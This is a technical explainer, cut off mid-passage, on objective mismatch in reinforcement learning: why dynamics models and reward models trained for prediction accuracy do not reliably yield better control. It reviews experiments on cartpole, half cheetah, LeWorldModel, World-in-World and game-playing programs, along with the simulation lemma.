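# Objective mismatch in model-based and preference-based reinforcement learning

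## What is objective mismatch?

Objective mismatch is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. It arises when someone optimises one objective in the hope that a second metric, often uncorrelated with the first, will also improve. The term and this definition come from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which studies controllers that rely on a learned model of their surroundings. Engineers train the model to predict accurately but judge the controller by the reward it collects. In simulated control tasks, more accurate prediction did not always lead to more reward.

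Automated driving is a familiar example of objective mismatch. Developers typically build the module that forecasts trajectories separately from the controller that drives the car (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extended the term to language models, where the learned part is a model of human preferences.

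A difference between the two objectives matters only when the model has errors. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, argues that in control engineering an exact model is the best one for every application, while the quality of an approximate model depends on its use. Nearly all practical models have such errors according to Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, because they are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces the true environment.

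### The model-based loop

Cartpole is a standard test problem. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to it, and the program pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state $s$ holds the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed; the action $a$ is the push. After each push the environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ according to its true dynamics $M(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects in the real environment, usually discounted, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value function $V(s)$ gives the return to expect from state $s$ onward. The goal is a policy with the highest possible expected return:

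$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Because $M$ is unknown, model-free methods adjust the policy directly from real experience. Model-based methods fit a dynamics model $\hat M$ to approximate $M$ and use it to find the policy. Their main attraction is that a trial inside $\hat M$ takes only computation, while a trial on a real robot takes time and wears out hardware. Wei and colleagues add that a program with an explicit model can plan for changing goals, and that its designers can inspect the model when something goes wrong.

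Training repeats three steps until the time budget runs out. The program acts in the environment and stores each transition $(s,a,r,s')$, refits $\hat M$ to all transitions stored so far, and then improves the policy with the refitted model.

The fitting step nearly always uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that maximize the log-probability $\hat M$ assigns to the observed next states. For a model that predicts a Gaussian of fixed width around a best guess, this is ordinary least squares.

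Methods vary more in how they then use the model to produce a policy. In model predictive control, the method that Lambert and colleagues studied, the program searches at every step for the sequence of future actions with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. The search can be crude. The cross-entropy method, a common choice, draws random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, draws new sequences around those, and repeats. The alternative is to let the current policy act inside $\hat M$ and train it on the simulated experience. Dyna, an early system of this type, mixed that experience with real data.

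Lambert and colleagues write the two optimisation problems of the loop next to each other. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the dynamics model and $T$ for the number of steps the planner looks ahead, they are

$$\text{Training:}\quad \max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat M_\theta(s'_i\,|\,s_i,a_i)$$

$$\text{Control:}\quad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat M_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)\Big]$$

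The reward $r$ appears only in the second line, so for a given dataset the first problem has the same solution whatever the task. Each of the $N$ stored transitions counts equally, whether it lies on the way to the goal or in a region that no sensible policy would visit. The second problem treats $\theta$ as constant, so the planner optimises against the model's predictions, including their errors. The reward affects the model only indirectly, because the policy determines which transitions enter the next round of data. Lambert and colleagues set this feedback aside and study both problems for a fixed dataset, which simplifies the analysis but removes one way a running system might correct itself.

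Training the model and the policy on separate objectives can still produce a good policy. Murphy, following earlier work, presents the loop as a game with two players. One picks $\hat M$ to minimise prediction error on the states that the current policy visits in reality, and the other picks $\pi$ to maximise return inside $\hat M$. If they reach a point where the model predicts the policy's real behaviour well and no other policy does much better inside the model, there is a limit on how far the policy's real return can fall below the optimum. This limit depends on how close each player is to solving its own problem, and on how much the states that the best policy would visit inside $\hat M$ differ from those it would visit in reality. The guarantee is useful mainly when the model is accurate.

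### Where the habit of fitting for accuracy came from

Model-based reinforcement learning took its fitting step from system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements. Gevers dates the arrival of maximum likelihood in control to 1965. From then until the late 1980s, engineers worked in two separate steps. They identified the best model they could, then designed a controller as though that model were the true system, an approach known as certainty equivalence.

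Lambert and colleagues list three assumptions behind fitting a model for accuracy first and considering the task afterwards: the experimenter collects trajectories that cover the whole space of states and actions, the amount of data is practically unlimited, and the result is a global model, accurate enough everywhere that an engineer can reuse it for any task. This approach makes sense when all three hold.

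A data-efficient learner violates all of these conditions. It gathers experience with its current policy, which is already directed toward the goal, so its data cluster around a few trajectories and leave much of the state space unsampled. It is meant to learn from few trials, so it cannot rely on unlimited data. A flexible neural network fitted to such data is accurate near the trajectories it was trained on, with no guarantee of accuracy elsewhere. Lambert and colleagues note that this last weakness often causes no immediate trouble, because researchers rarely test whether a learned model generalises.

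The study's datasets illustrate the gap. For cartpole, an even grid over the state and action space had 16,807 points ($7^5$, from seven levels for each of the four state variables and the push). The data from a trial that had solved the task had 3,780 points, and the expert dataset had 2,400. Half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has more than twenty state and action dimensions. An even grid was impractical there, because seven levels in just twenty dimensions make about 80 quadrillion points. The study instead used 200,000 randomly sampled points, which barely cover a space of that size.

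Even perfect coverage does not guarantee an accurate model. The classical way to get coverage is "persistent excitation", in which the experimenter keeps perturbing the system until the data cover the space. Ross and Bagnell (2012) observe in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this remedy also assumes the true system belongs to the class of models under consideration, for instance the linear ones. When that assumption holds, enough data eventually identify the right model. Otherwise, some error remains however much data the experimenter collects, and it matters where that error falls.

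Ross and Bagnell illustrate the danger with an engineer who fits a helicopter model to flights near a desired trajectory, perhaps recorded from an expert pilot. The training error is small, but the policy computed from the model flies the helicopter into conditions those flights didn't cover, where the model is inaccurate. They also report that engineers had long handled this problem manually. When a controller performed poorly on the real system, the engineers collected new data where the model seemed weak, refitted it, and tried again. Control performance then influences the model only through the engineer's choice of what data to collect next, because the fitting criterion stays the same.

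Control theorists went further than this workaround. From about 1990, a research programme called "identification for control" judged a model by the controller it produced. Gevers gives a small example of how this can change the assessment of a model. The true system has the transfer function $1/(s+1)$ and the model has $1/s$ (here $s$ is a frequency variable, not a state). Under a constant input, the true system levels off while the model's output grows without limit, so the model is a poor description of the system. With feedback of gain $K$, the system becomes $K/(s+1+K)$ and the model becomes $K/(s+K)$. At $K = 100$, where the controller strongly corrects any deviation, the two differ by about one per cent. The model is therefore adequate for that controller, though it would not be with weak feedback.

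The example also shows that the problem is circular, because whether a model is good enough depends on the controller, which the engineer computes from the model. For Gevers, the ideal is to design the identification so that the resulting controller performs as well as possible on the true system, but he calls that problem impossible to solve in full generality. In practice, engineers alternated between updating the model and updating the controller, using data recorded while the current controller was running. These schemes spread quickly in industry, although they do not always converge to a stable system.

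Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, found that when the true system belongs to the model class, identifying the model from data collected under feedback yields the best controller. Lambert and colleagues cite this result to argue that the model-based reinforcement learning loop should improve on the older two-step procedure if the classical assumptions held, but they argue that those assumptions fail.

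A related difficulty appeared even earlier in adaptive control, where the model changes while the controller runs. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) traces it to work by Borkar and Varaiya in 1979. A model updated only on the outcomes of the actions the controller chose can predict those outcomes accurately but remain wrong about untried actions that would have reached the goal. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy called reward-biased maximum likelihood, which biases the fit towards models under which a high reward is attainable. The problem got its name only in 2020, when Lambert and colleagues stated it formally for learned neural-network models and reported measurements. When Wei and colleagues surveyed solutions three years later, they followed the 2020 paper's references back to older work that had never used the term, and ended up with 46 papers.

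The term has since spread to world models, which are dynamics models learned from rich observations such as video. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists objective mismatch among the field's open challenges, along with small prediction errors that build up over long rollouts. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) identifies the same problem in ranking world models by the visual quality of the images they generate. It states that global accuracy is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a model of finite capacity cannot achieve it.

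Objective mismatch can remain even when the model predicts something different. Some world models predict a compressed encoding of the next image instead of its pixels, and *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) measures the mismatch in such models.

### Learning a reward from preferences

Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn raw language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, the policy $\pi$ is the language model, which receives a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$. The reward comes once, for the whole response, so Lambert and Calandra treat the task as a one-step decision problem, with no later states to plan for. The dynamics don't have to be learned, because each new word is added to the text so far. The model-based methods above usually assume the reward function is known, but nobody can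 write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn the reward function from human judgements.

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, most simply two at a time, and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model $\hat r$, typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, to give the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. The standard loss is

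$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model's training loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, in which the probability that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. When the scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

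Minimising this loss over a dataset maximises the log-likelihood of the annotators' choices, just as model-based reinforcement learning maximises the log-likelihood of transitions. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, not their absolute level.

Developers check a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred response higher. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported that accuracy usually reaches a maximum of 60 to 75 per cent, and thought reward models were unlikely ever to reach 100 per cent.

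The reward model then takes the place of the missing reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

on average over the prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it: take the responses that $\pi$ produces and average the logarithm of how much more probable they are under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point and a small one gives the learned reward more say.

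Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training of the language model. Developers draw N responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring one. N controls how hard the procedure optimises. At N = 1, the reward model has no influence. At N = 16, the chosen response sits, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the scores that $\hat r$ gives to the language model's responses. Whether a person would also place it that high depends on how well $\hat r$ tracks human judgement among the responses it scores highest.

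RLHF and model-based RL share two core steps. Developers first check how well a learned model predicts held-out data, which are transitions in model-based RL and preference labels in RLHF. They then use an optimiser to search for the actions or responses that score highest under that model. In RLHF, developers also test the finished assistant.

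## Does a model that predicts better also control better?

Experiments since 2020 suggest that improving a crude model's predictions usually improves its control. Among models that already predict fairly well, however, the more accurate one often does no better at the task, and in a few tests it does much worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators and games, and most of the 2026 results come from small preprint studies.

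### The 2020 experiments

Lambert and colleagues tested whether models with a higher likelihood also led to higher reward. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half cheetah using PETS, an algorithm whose neural networks predict a probability distribution over the next state and whose planner searches for actions with the cross-entropy method. For each model, they recorded the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood on three kinds of data: expert trajectories (with rewards above 179 on cartpole and above 10,000 on half cheetah), data that PETS had collected while learning, and points from the whole state and action space.

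On the expert data, Lambert and colleagues found that models with higher likelihood tended to give higher reward, though with a lot of scatter. This trend broke down as the data covered more of the space, and the whole-space data showed no clear pattern for either task. The half-cheetah models also fell into two groups on the expert data, a split the researchers link to early trials where the runner got into trouble and could not recover.

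The scatter on the expert data is stronger evidence against accuracy as a guide to control than the whole-space result is, because a good controller passes through the states in the expert data. The whole-space score mostly reflects predictions about states the controller never enters, where errors don't affect control.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cartpole models of each type on the grid data and re-ran the controller after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Networks that predict a distribution, alone or in ensembles, reached a high reward and then lost some of it, even though their validation loss was still improving slowly at epoch 500. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have produced a worse controller than one available much earlier in training. Networks that output a single best guess never reached full performance, even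 on this simple task.

The models' error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward dropped, which the researchers took as a hint that the mismatch may be preventable in simple tasks. In the reverse test, they trained models only on on-policy data, and the error on the grid soon grew. They ran neither test on half cheetah, where PETS trains its models in stages on a growing dataset.

Lambert and colleagues tried to alter a model so that it controlled worse without predicting worse. The model came from the end of a PETS run on cartpole, earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on its on-policy validation data. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward, and penalised any change that lowered the likelihood. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that needs a score for each candidate but no gradients.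 The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The pushes planned with the original and altered models looked much alike, apart from a peak at step 25.

The attack shows that two models can have equal likelihood and perform very differently when used for control. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces a model that predicts well but controls poorly, because it searched for the worst case and started from a single model. Lambert and colleagues conclude only that the parameters that give a low loss cover a wider region than those that also give a high reward.

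They also tried a remedy, which was to make the model care most about transitions near the path that solves the task. If $\ell(\hat y, y)$ is the usual loss for predicting $\hat y$ when the outcome was $y$, the new loss is

$$\omega(y)\,\ell(\hat y, y), \qquad \omega(y) = c\,e^{-d^*(y)}$$

where $d^*$ is the distance from the transition to the nearest of 200 points on an expert trajectory and $c$ is a scaling constant. A transition at distance 1 counts for 37 per cent as much as one on the trajectory, and at distance 3 for 5 per cent.

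To test reweighting, the researchers sampled 25 million cartpole transitions evenly across the space. They drew training sets of between 10 and 2,500 points from these, some confined to a narrow band around the expert trajectory and others spread across almost all of the space. With small training sets, the reweighted models earned more reward than ordinary ones. With larger sets, their results varied more from trial to trial. Training only on points very close to the trajectory hurt performance, because the planner tries random action sequences, so the model must also work slightly off the trajectory.

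This reweighting is hard to use on a new task because computing the distance $d^*$ requires the optimal trajectory, which is what the training is meant to find. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a future method could alternate between estimating the trajectory and reweighting the data, but they did not build one.

### World models that predict encodings

Three preprints from 2026 tested for the same gap in LeWorldModel, a world model with fewer than 20 million parameters that encodes an image as 192 numbers. To plan, the cross-entropy method searches for actions whose predicted final encoding is closest to that of a goal image. Developers often choose between versions of such a model by one-step prediction error.

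Errors in encodings are hard to compare because each model has its own scale, so *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* converts them to physical units. The researchers fitted a decoder that reads quantities such as position and angle from the encodings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted encodings. They then trained the released LeWorldModel checkpoints for five more epochs in three environments, using three training seeds, and measured planning success on 50 test trajectories under each of three planning seeds.

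In PushT, where the task is to push a block across a flat surface, the first extra epoch cut the prediction error by 32 per cent and raised the success rate from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. Over the next four epochs, the error fell for every training seed, by a further 11 per cent, but the success rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Across the 15 checkpoints from these five epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

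That near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers estimate that the smallest difference a single evaluation can detect is roughly 4 to 7 points. If success had kept rising at the rate of the first epoch, cutting the error by another 11 per cent would have added about 1.5 points, which noise could easily hide. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the task had become too easy to improve on. In test cases that began where training data were sparse, success started at 80 per cent, rose to 89.2 after one epoch and then slipped to 87.5.

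The contrast is clearer in TwoRoom, where a dot has to travel through two rooms joined by a door. The unmodified model already reached 82 to 88 per cent of its goals. Five more epochs of training removed 93 per cent of the prediction error, but the success rate changed by −0.7 points (95 per cent interval −4.2 to +3.1), so the extra training achieved little, if any, of the possible gain.

Prediction accuracy and control were also linked in the PushT data. Where training data were sparse, the unmodified model predicted the block's position less accurately and planned less well, and its success rate was 18 points lower than in well-covered regions (95 per cent interval 2 to 39). However, the sparse regions lie near the edge of the workspace, where the task may simply be harder.

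The two other preprints come from one independent researcher. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compares the released LeWorldModel weights on TwoRoom with two versions trained for the study, one before and one after corrections to the data pipeline. The success figures in the table for a given goal distance all come from the same 50 episodes. An error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves.

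| Version | One-step error | Past frames used | Success, goal 25 frames away | Success, goal 100 frames away, 50 steps | Success, goal 100 frames away, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 0.829 | 1 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 3 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| After corrections | 0.116 | 3 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | n/a | n/a | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For nearby goals, the more accurate versions succeeded more often, although 50 episodes are too few to establish the differences. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001 against each of the other two with 50 steps). The two accurate versions overshot and, on average, finished those 50 steps farther from the goal than random actions did.

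Singh writes that choosing by prediction error would have picked the worst of the three planners. The figures do not support this, because the planner with the lowest prediction error came second, and its lead over the released weights could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

Accuracy may not explain the difference between the versions. The one that planned best over long distances uses one past frame, while the other two use three, and Singh says that one cannot separate the effect of context length from that of accuracy with only three checkpoints. The versions also differed in how they received actions and pixels, and each came from a single training run.

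The follow-up study, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), found that the corrected model predicted well even 75 steps ahead, when its error was only 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The problem was instead the score the planner minimised, the squared distance between encodings. In an arena roughly 192 units across, this score stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart, and it fell beyond about 120 units. At those larger distances, a planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal.

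Singh replaced that score with a small network that estimates how many frames separate two images. Success on distant goals rose from 26 to 98 per cent without any change to the world model. A simpler score, the distance between positions decoded from the encodings, gave 88 per cent success.

Singh concludes that the most accurate predictor plans best once the score is sound. This holds for the two checkpoints tested with a new score. With decoded positions, the corrected version reached 88 per cent of distant goals and the less accurate released weights reached 70 per cent. But the least accurate version was tested only with the old score, so its 80 per cent cannot be compared directly with those results. Singh also claims that long-distance success ranks inversely with accuracy across four checkpoints. The paper's table contradicts this, since the version with an error of 0.116 beat the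 one with 0.410. The table also lists no error for a third version.

### Models that look realistic

Developers often rank video generators by visual quality, which is a looser standard than prediction accuracy. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) tests whether better-looking models help an agent more. Its platform runs in a closed loop, where each action changes what the agent observes next. A policy, such as a vision-language model, proposes several plans, and the world model generates a view of where each plan would lead. The agent scores these views, carries out the best plan and starts again from what it now sees.

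In the largest of the four tasks, which has 551 episodes, the agent moves around a scanned building to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. The vision-language model alone succeeded in 50.3 per cent of episodes. Every world model raised the success rate, to between 55.4 and 64.8 per cent, but visual quality did not predict the size of the gain. Zhang and colleagues measured quality with two automatic scores trained to match human preferences. Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter generator that makes attractive clips, reached 58.3 per cent as released. SVD, about a tenth of its size, reached 61.0 per cent after further training on observations paired with actions. The same training raised Wan2.1's success rate to 62.6 per cent.

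With 551 episodes, the standard error of a success rate is about two points, so the exact order of closely ranked models means little. The gain of trained over untrained versions is more convincing because it appears repeatedly. SVD's success rate also rose from 56.8 to 61.0 per cent as the number of training examples grew from 400 to 80,000.

Success rates were higher for models that scored better on a different measure, which Zhang and colleagues call controllability. It compares the generated view with the view the agent would actually have had after the same actions, using LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look. Controllability is therefore a form of prediction accuracy, so the study is evidence against judging world models by how good their images look and some evidence for judging them by how well they predict the results of actions. The top score of 64.8 per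 cent does not fit this account easily, because it belongs to Runway Gen4, a proprietary generator that takes text prompts and had no extra training.

The benefit also depends on the task and the policy. In navigation to a place shown in a photograph, the best world model raised success from 35.4 to 46.5 per cent. In robot manipulation, none of the five generators improved on the vision-language model's 44.5 per cent without further training. The best generator after further training reached 46.5 per cent, a difference too small to mean much over 200 episodes. The same trained generator helped a weaker manipulation policy far more, raising its success from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent.

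Robots that will work near humans often train against simulated people first, and these simulations are also usually judged by their realism. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) asked whether training against the most lifelike simulated people produces the best robots. They built eight models of motorway drivers, six fitted to recordings of German traffic, and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained robot policies against each model with three seeds, then tested every policy against separately prepared versions of all the models in its domain.

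Some of the realism scores were misleading. One uses the average KL divergence to compare the simulated drivers' speeds, accelerations and distances to the car in front with those of real drivers, and a lower score means they are more similar. A neural network fitted to the recordings had the best score, 0.03, but a crash rate of 63 per cent. Cars that accelerated at random scored 0.05 and had a crash rate of 91 per cent. Three traditional rule-based models scored between 0.23 and 0.31 and almost never crashed.

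To compare such scores with training value, Jiang and colleagues let each metric choose the model it rated highest and looked at how good a policy that model had trained. If $R$ is a policy's average reward across all the test models, then

$$\text{regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

A regret of 0 means the metric chose the most useful model, and 1 means it chose the least useful. Jiang and colleagues found no metric that predicted policy performance consistently across both domains and different ways of representing the trajectories. They also found that a policy can do better after training against a distribution of behaviour that differs from the one it will face, even when the designers know the true distribution.

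Two features of the design limit these conclusions. First, no real people took part, and the test traffic included the random and crash-prone drivers, so a policy's reward partly reflects how well it handles traffic not found on any real road. Second, Jiang and colleagues describe their benchmark for a useless metric as choosing a model at random, but they compute it as the average regret of the metrics themselves. Unless all the metrics tie, some must do worse than that average, even if all of them are good.

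### Programs that pass their test and lose

A language model can also write a world model as a program. Given the rules of a game and some sample play, it writes code that computes the result of each move, and a search algorithm uses the code to choose moves. The program usually has to reproduce every transition in a set of random games before anyone uses it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined whether a search algorithm plays well with a program that passes this test.

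In small games with complete rules, a model that predicted better also controlled better. Aguilar Martín tried a larger version of tic-tac-toe, a small chess-like game and a board game called Trike. Every program that passed the accuracy test on random play was also correct, or very nearly so, in the states that the search visited. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check completely, a program that had passed made no relevant error in any of the 5,478 reachable states.

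A failure requires a rule that random play almost never triggers but good play often does. Such rules were hard to find. Among six candidates, those that mattered in skilled play also came up often in random play. Aguilar Martín therefore added a tiebreak to the chess-like game. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5 per cent of random games and roughly half of games between competent players.

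A handwritten model that left out the tiebreak passed the test with 100 per cent accuracy and was at least 98 per cent accurate on the states its own search visited. It won 40.4 per cent of 2,400 games (counting draws as half) against an opponent that searched with the true rules. When both sides had the true rules, the figure was 49.5 per cent. Leaving out the rule thus lowered this figure by 9.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.5 to 11.7 over 20 seeds.

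Programs written by a language model from incomplete rules did worse still. Nine of 20 passed the test, and for all nine the sample happened to contain no game decided by the tiebreak. These nine won 34.5 per cent of their games. When the language model had the full rules, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1 per cent, so the missing rule caused most of the shortfall.

Aguilar Martín sums up the risk in a formula. If a random game triggers the rule with probability $r$ and the test contains $N$ independent games, then

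$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

The second factor is the chance that the rule never comes up in the test. With $r = 0.0253$ and the 40 games used here, it is about 36 per cent. With 200 games it drops below 1 per cent, so for this rule a longer test would be enough. A rule ten times rarer would need about ten times as many games. The formula covers only rules that never come up in the test, not cases where the language model has examples of a rule and still cannot write it down, which happened repeatedly in the experiments.

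### Tests that track success more closely

One improvement is to measure accuracy in the situations a competent controller reaches. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with Beacon, a tiny hidden-information game built for the purpose. A handwritten model that made incorrect inferences from observations had no errors in 8,156 checks on random games, but lost every game when used to play. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner exposed 4 errors in 8,190 checks, enough to reject the model. However, this check needs a planner that already plays the true game well, much as Lambert and colleagues' reweighting needed an expert trajectory.

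It also helps to test the score the planner uses, not only the predictions that feed into it. Across four LeWorldModel checkpoints, Singh measured how well the distance between encodings ranked pairs of positions by their true distance. The rank correlations were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, and the success rates on distant goals were 80, 66, 26 and 14 per cent respectively. Both measures put the checkpoints in the same order, but with only four checkpoints and one training run each, this could be luck. The differences in input format affect this comparison too.

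The most direct way to test a model's effect on control is to run the controller in a closed loop and count how often it succeeds, but the result can be very noisy. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, the unmodified model's success rate on OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional manipulation task, ranged from 58 to 84 per cent depending only on the planning seed. A single run could therefore show a gain of ten points or more where there was none. The paper recommends comparing models on matched seeds and reporting the spread along with the mean.

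Success rates also depend on how the experimenter sets the goals. The released model's success on the same 50 TwoRoom episodes fell from 84 to 8 per cent when Singh changed how the test defined the goal, even though the second test allowed three times as many steps. A careful comparison on one checkpoint may also not hold for the next. Singh fixed the design and episodes of one test in advance and found that one version of LeWorldModel had a success rate 39 percentage points higher for goals in the same room than for goals behind the wall. With the corrected version, the difference was −6 points, which could be due to chance.

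## Why can prediction accuracy and task success come apart?

A dynamics model without errors would predict every policy's real return exactly, so accuracy is the right training objective as model error approaches zero. The simulation lemma extends this argument to models with small errors. But practical models have errors large enough that the lemma guarantees very little, and for several reasons, a more accurate model can be worse for planning.

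### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, and Wei and colleagues cite it as the usual justification for maximum-likelihood training. They use a later version from Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, which limits how wrong a model $\hat M$ can be about the return of a policy $\pi$:

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}\;+\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

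The left side is the gap between $\pi$'s return in the model and its return in reality. On the right, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The model error $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between $\pi$ and that data-collecting policy. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is squared because the model can make an error at any of those steps, and one error can make all the predicted rewards after it wrong.

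Maximum likelihood reduces the first term. The expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the KL divergence, so the model that maximizes it also has the lowest $\epsilon_{\hat M}$. The best policy inside the model falls short of the real optimum by at most twice the evaluation error (Lobel and Parr, 2024, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*). In the worst case, the model overestimates the chosen policy's value by the full error and underestimates the optimal policy's value by the same amount.

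The trouble is the size of the numbers. Take rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, a model error of 0.01 and no policy shift. No policy can earn more than $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, but the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2}\times\sqrt{0.01}\ \approx\ 1{,}400$$

The original statement by Xu and colleagues has no $\gamma$ in the numerator, which makes the bound 1,414. Lowering the bound to 10 requires a model error near $5\times10^{-7}$. The bound grows with the square root of the error, so the error has to fall by a factor of almost 20,000 to cut the bound by a factor of 140. If the next state has Gaussian noise and the model has the right noise level, an error of 0.01 means that the predicted average is off by about 0.14 standard deviations, and an error of $5\times10^{-7}$ means it is off by 0.001. A policy shift of 0.01 would add another 2,800 to the bound, more than a model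 error of the same size does.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr note that the usual derivation lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100 per cent. They instead track how much probability the real and predicted futures still share. If the model misplaces at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability in any one step, then after $t$ steps the two still share at least $(1-\delta)^t$. For rewards between 0 and 1, which the model predicts correctly, this gives an evaluation error of at most

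$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

A KL divergence of 0.01 allows $\delta$ to be as large as 0.07. If that holds in every state, the older bound for such rewards is 700 and the new one is 87.5, out of a possible 100. Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound exists under these conditions, using a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the model wrongly gives it a 7 per cent chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward, the predicted return is 12.5, while the true return is 100.

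Most models do much better than this worst case, where every error does the maximum harm. The lemma gives the same upper limit on harm for a harmless error as for a harmful one of the same size. The more accurate of two imperfect models has a lower limit, but it will not necessarily control better, because its errors may still do more harm.

Wei and colleagues add that both terms of the bound are hard to shrink. A misspecified model will have some error no matter how much data it is trained on, and keeping the policy shift small conflicts with the usual goal of training, which is to improve quickly on the policy that collected the data.

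### Limited capacity

When a model cannot represent everything, the likelihood determines what it leaves out. Suppose the state has two coordinates. One is a background value of +10 or −10, and the current state alone determines its next value. The other is a position of +1 or −1, which the action sets. The reward equals the position. Each coordinate takes its two values equally often in the data. The model can predict only one coordinate and outputs the average, zero, for the other.

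| The model predicts | Squared error | Predicted reward of the two actions | Expected real reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | $1^2 = 1$ | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Position | $10^2 = 100$ | −1 and +1 | 1 |

Least squares selects the background model because its error is a hundred times smaller. The two actions are identical in that model, so the planner can only choose at random, and its average reward is zero. With the position model, the planner always picks the right action. Over a long run with $\gamma = 0.99$, the average return is 0 with the background model and 100 with the position model. More data would not change the result, because the background model is the better predictor.

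The example depends on the units of the two coordinates. Rescaling both to the same spread, a common step, would make the two models tie. Rescaling helps less with images, where a moving background can fill thousands of pixels while the object that matters fills only a few. A model that predicts only the background then still has a lower total error than one that predicts only the object.

### Compounding error

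Most dynamics models learn to predict one step ahead, but a planner needs many steps. It gets them by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next input, so later predictions inherit earlier errors. How fast the errors grow depends on the system. Take one whose deviations are multiplied by $\rho$ at each step, and a model that adds a new error $e$ each time. After $h$ steps the total error is

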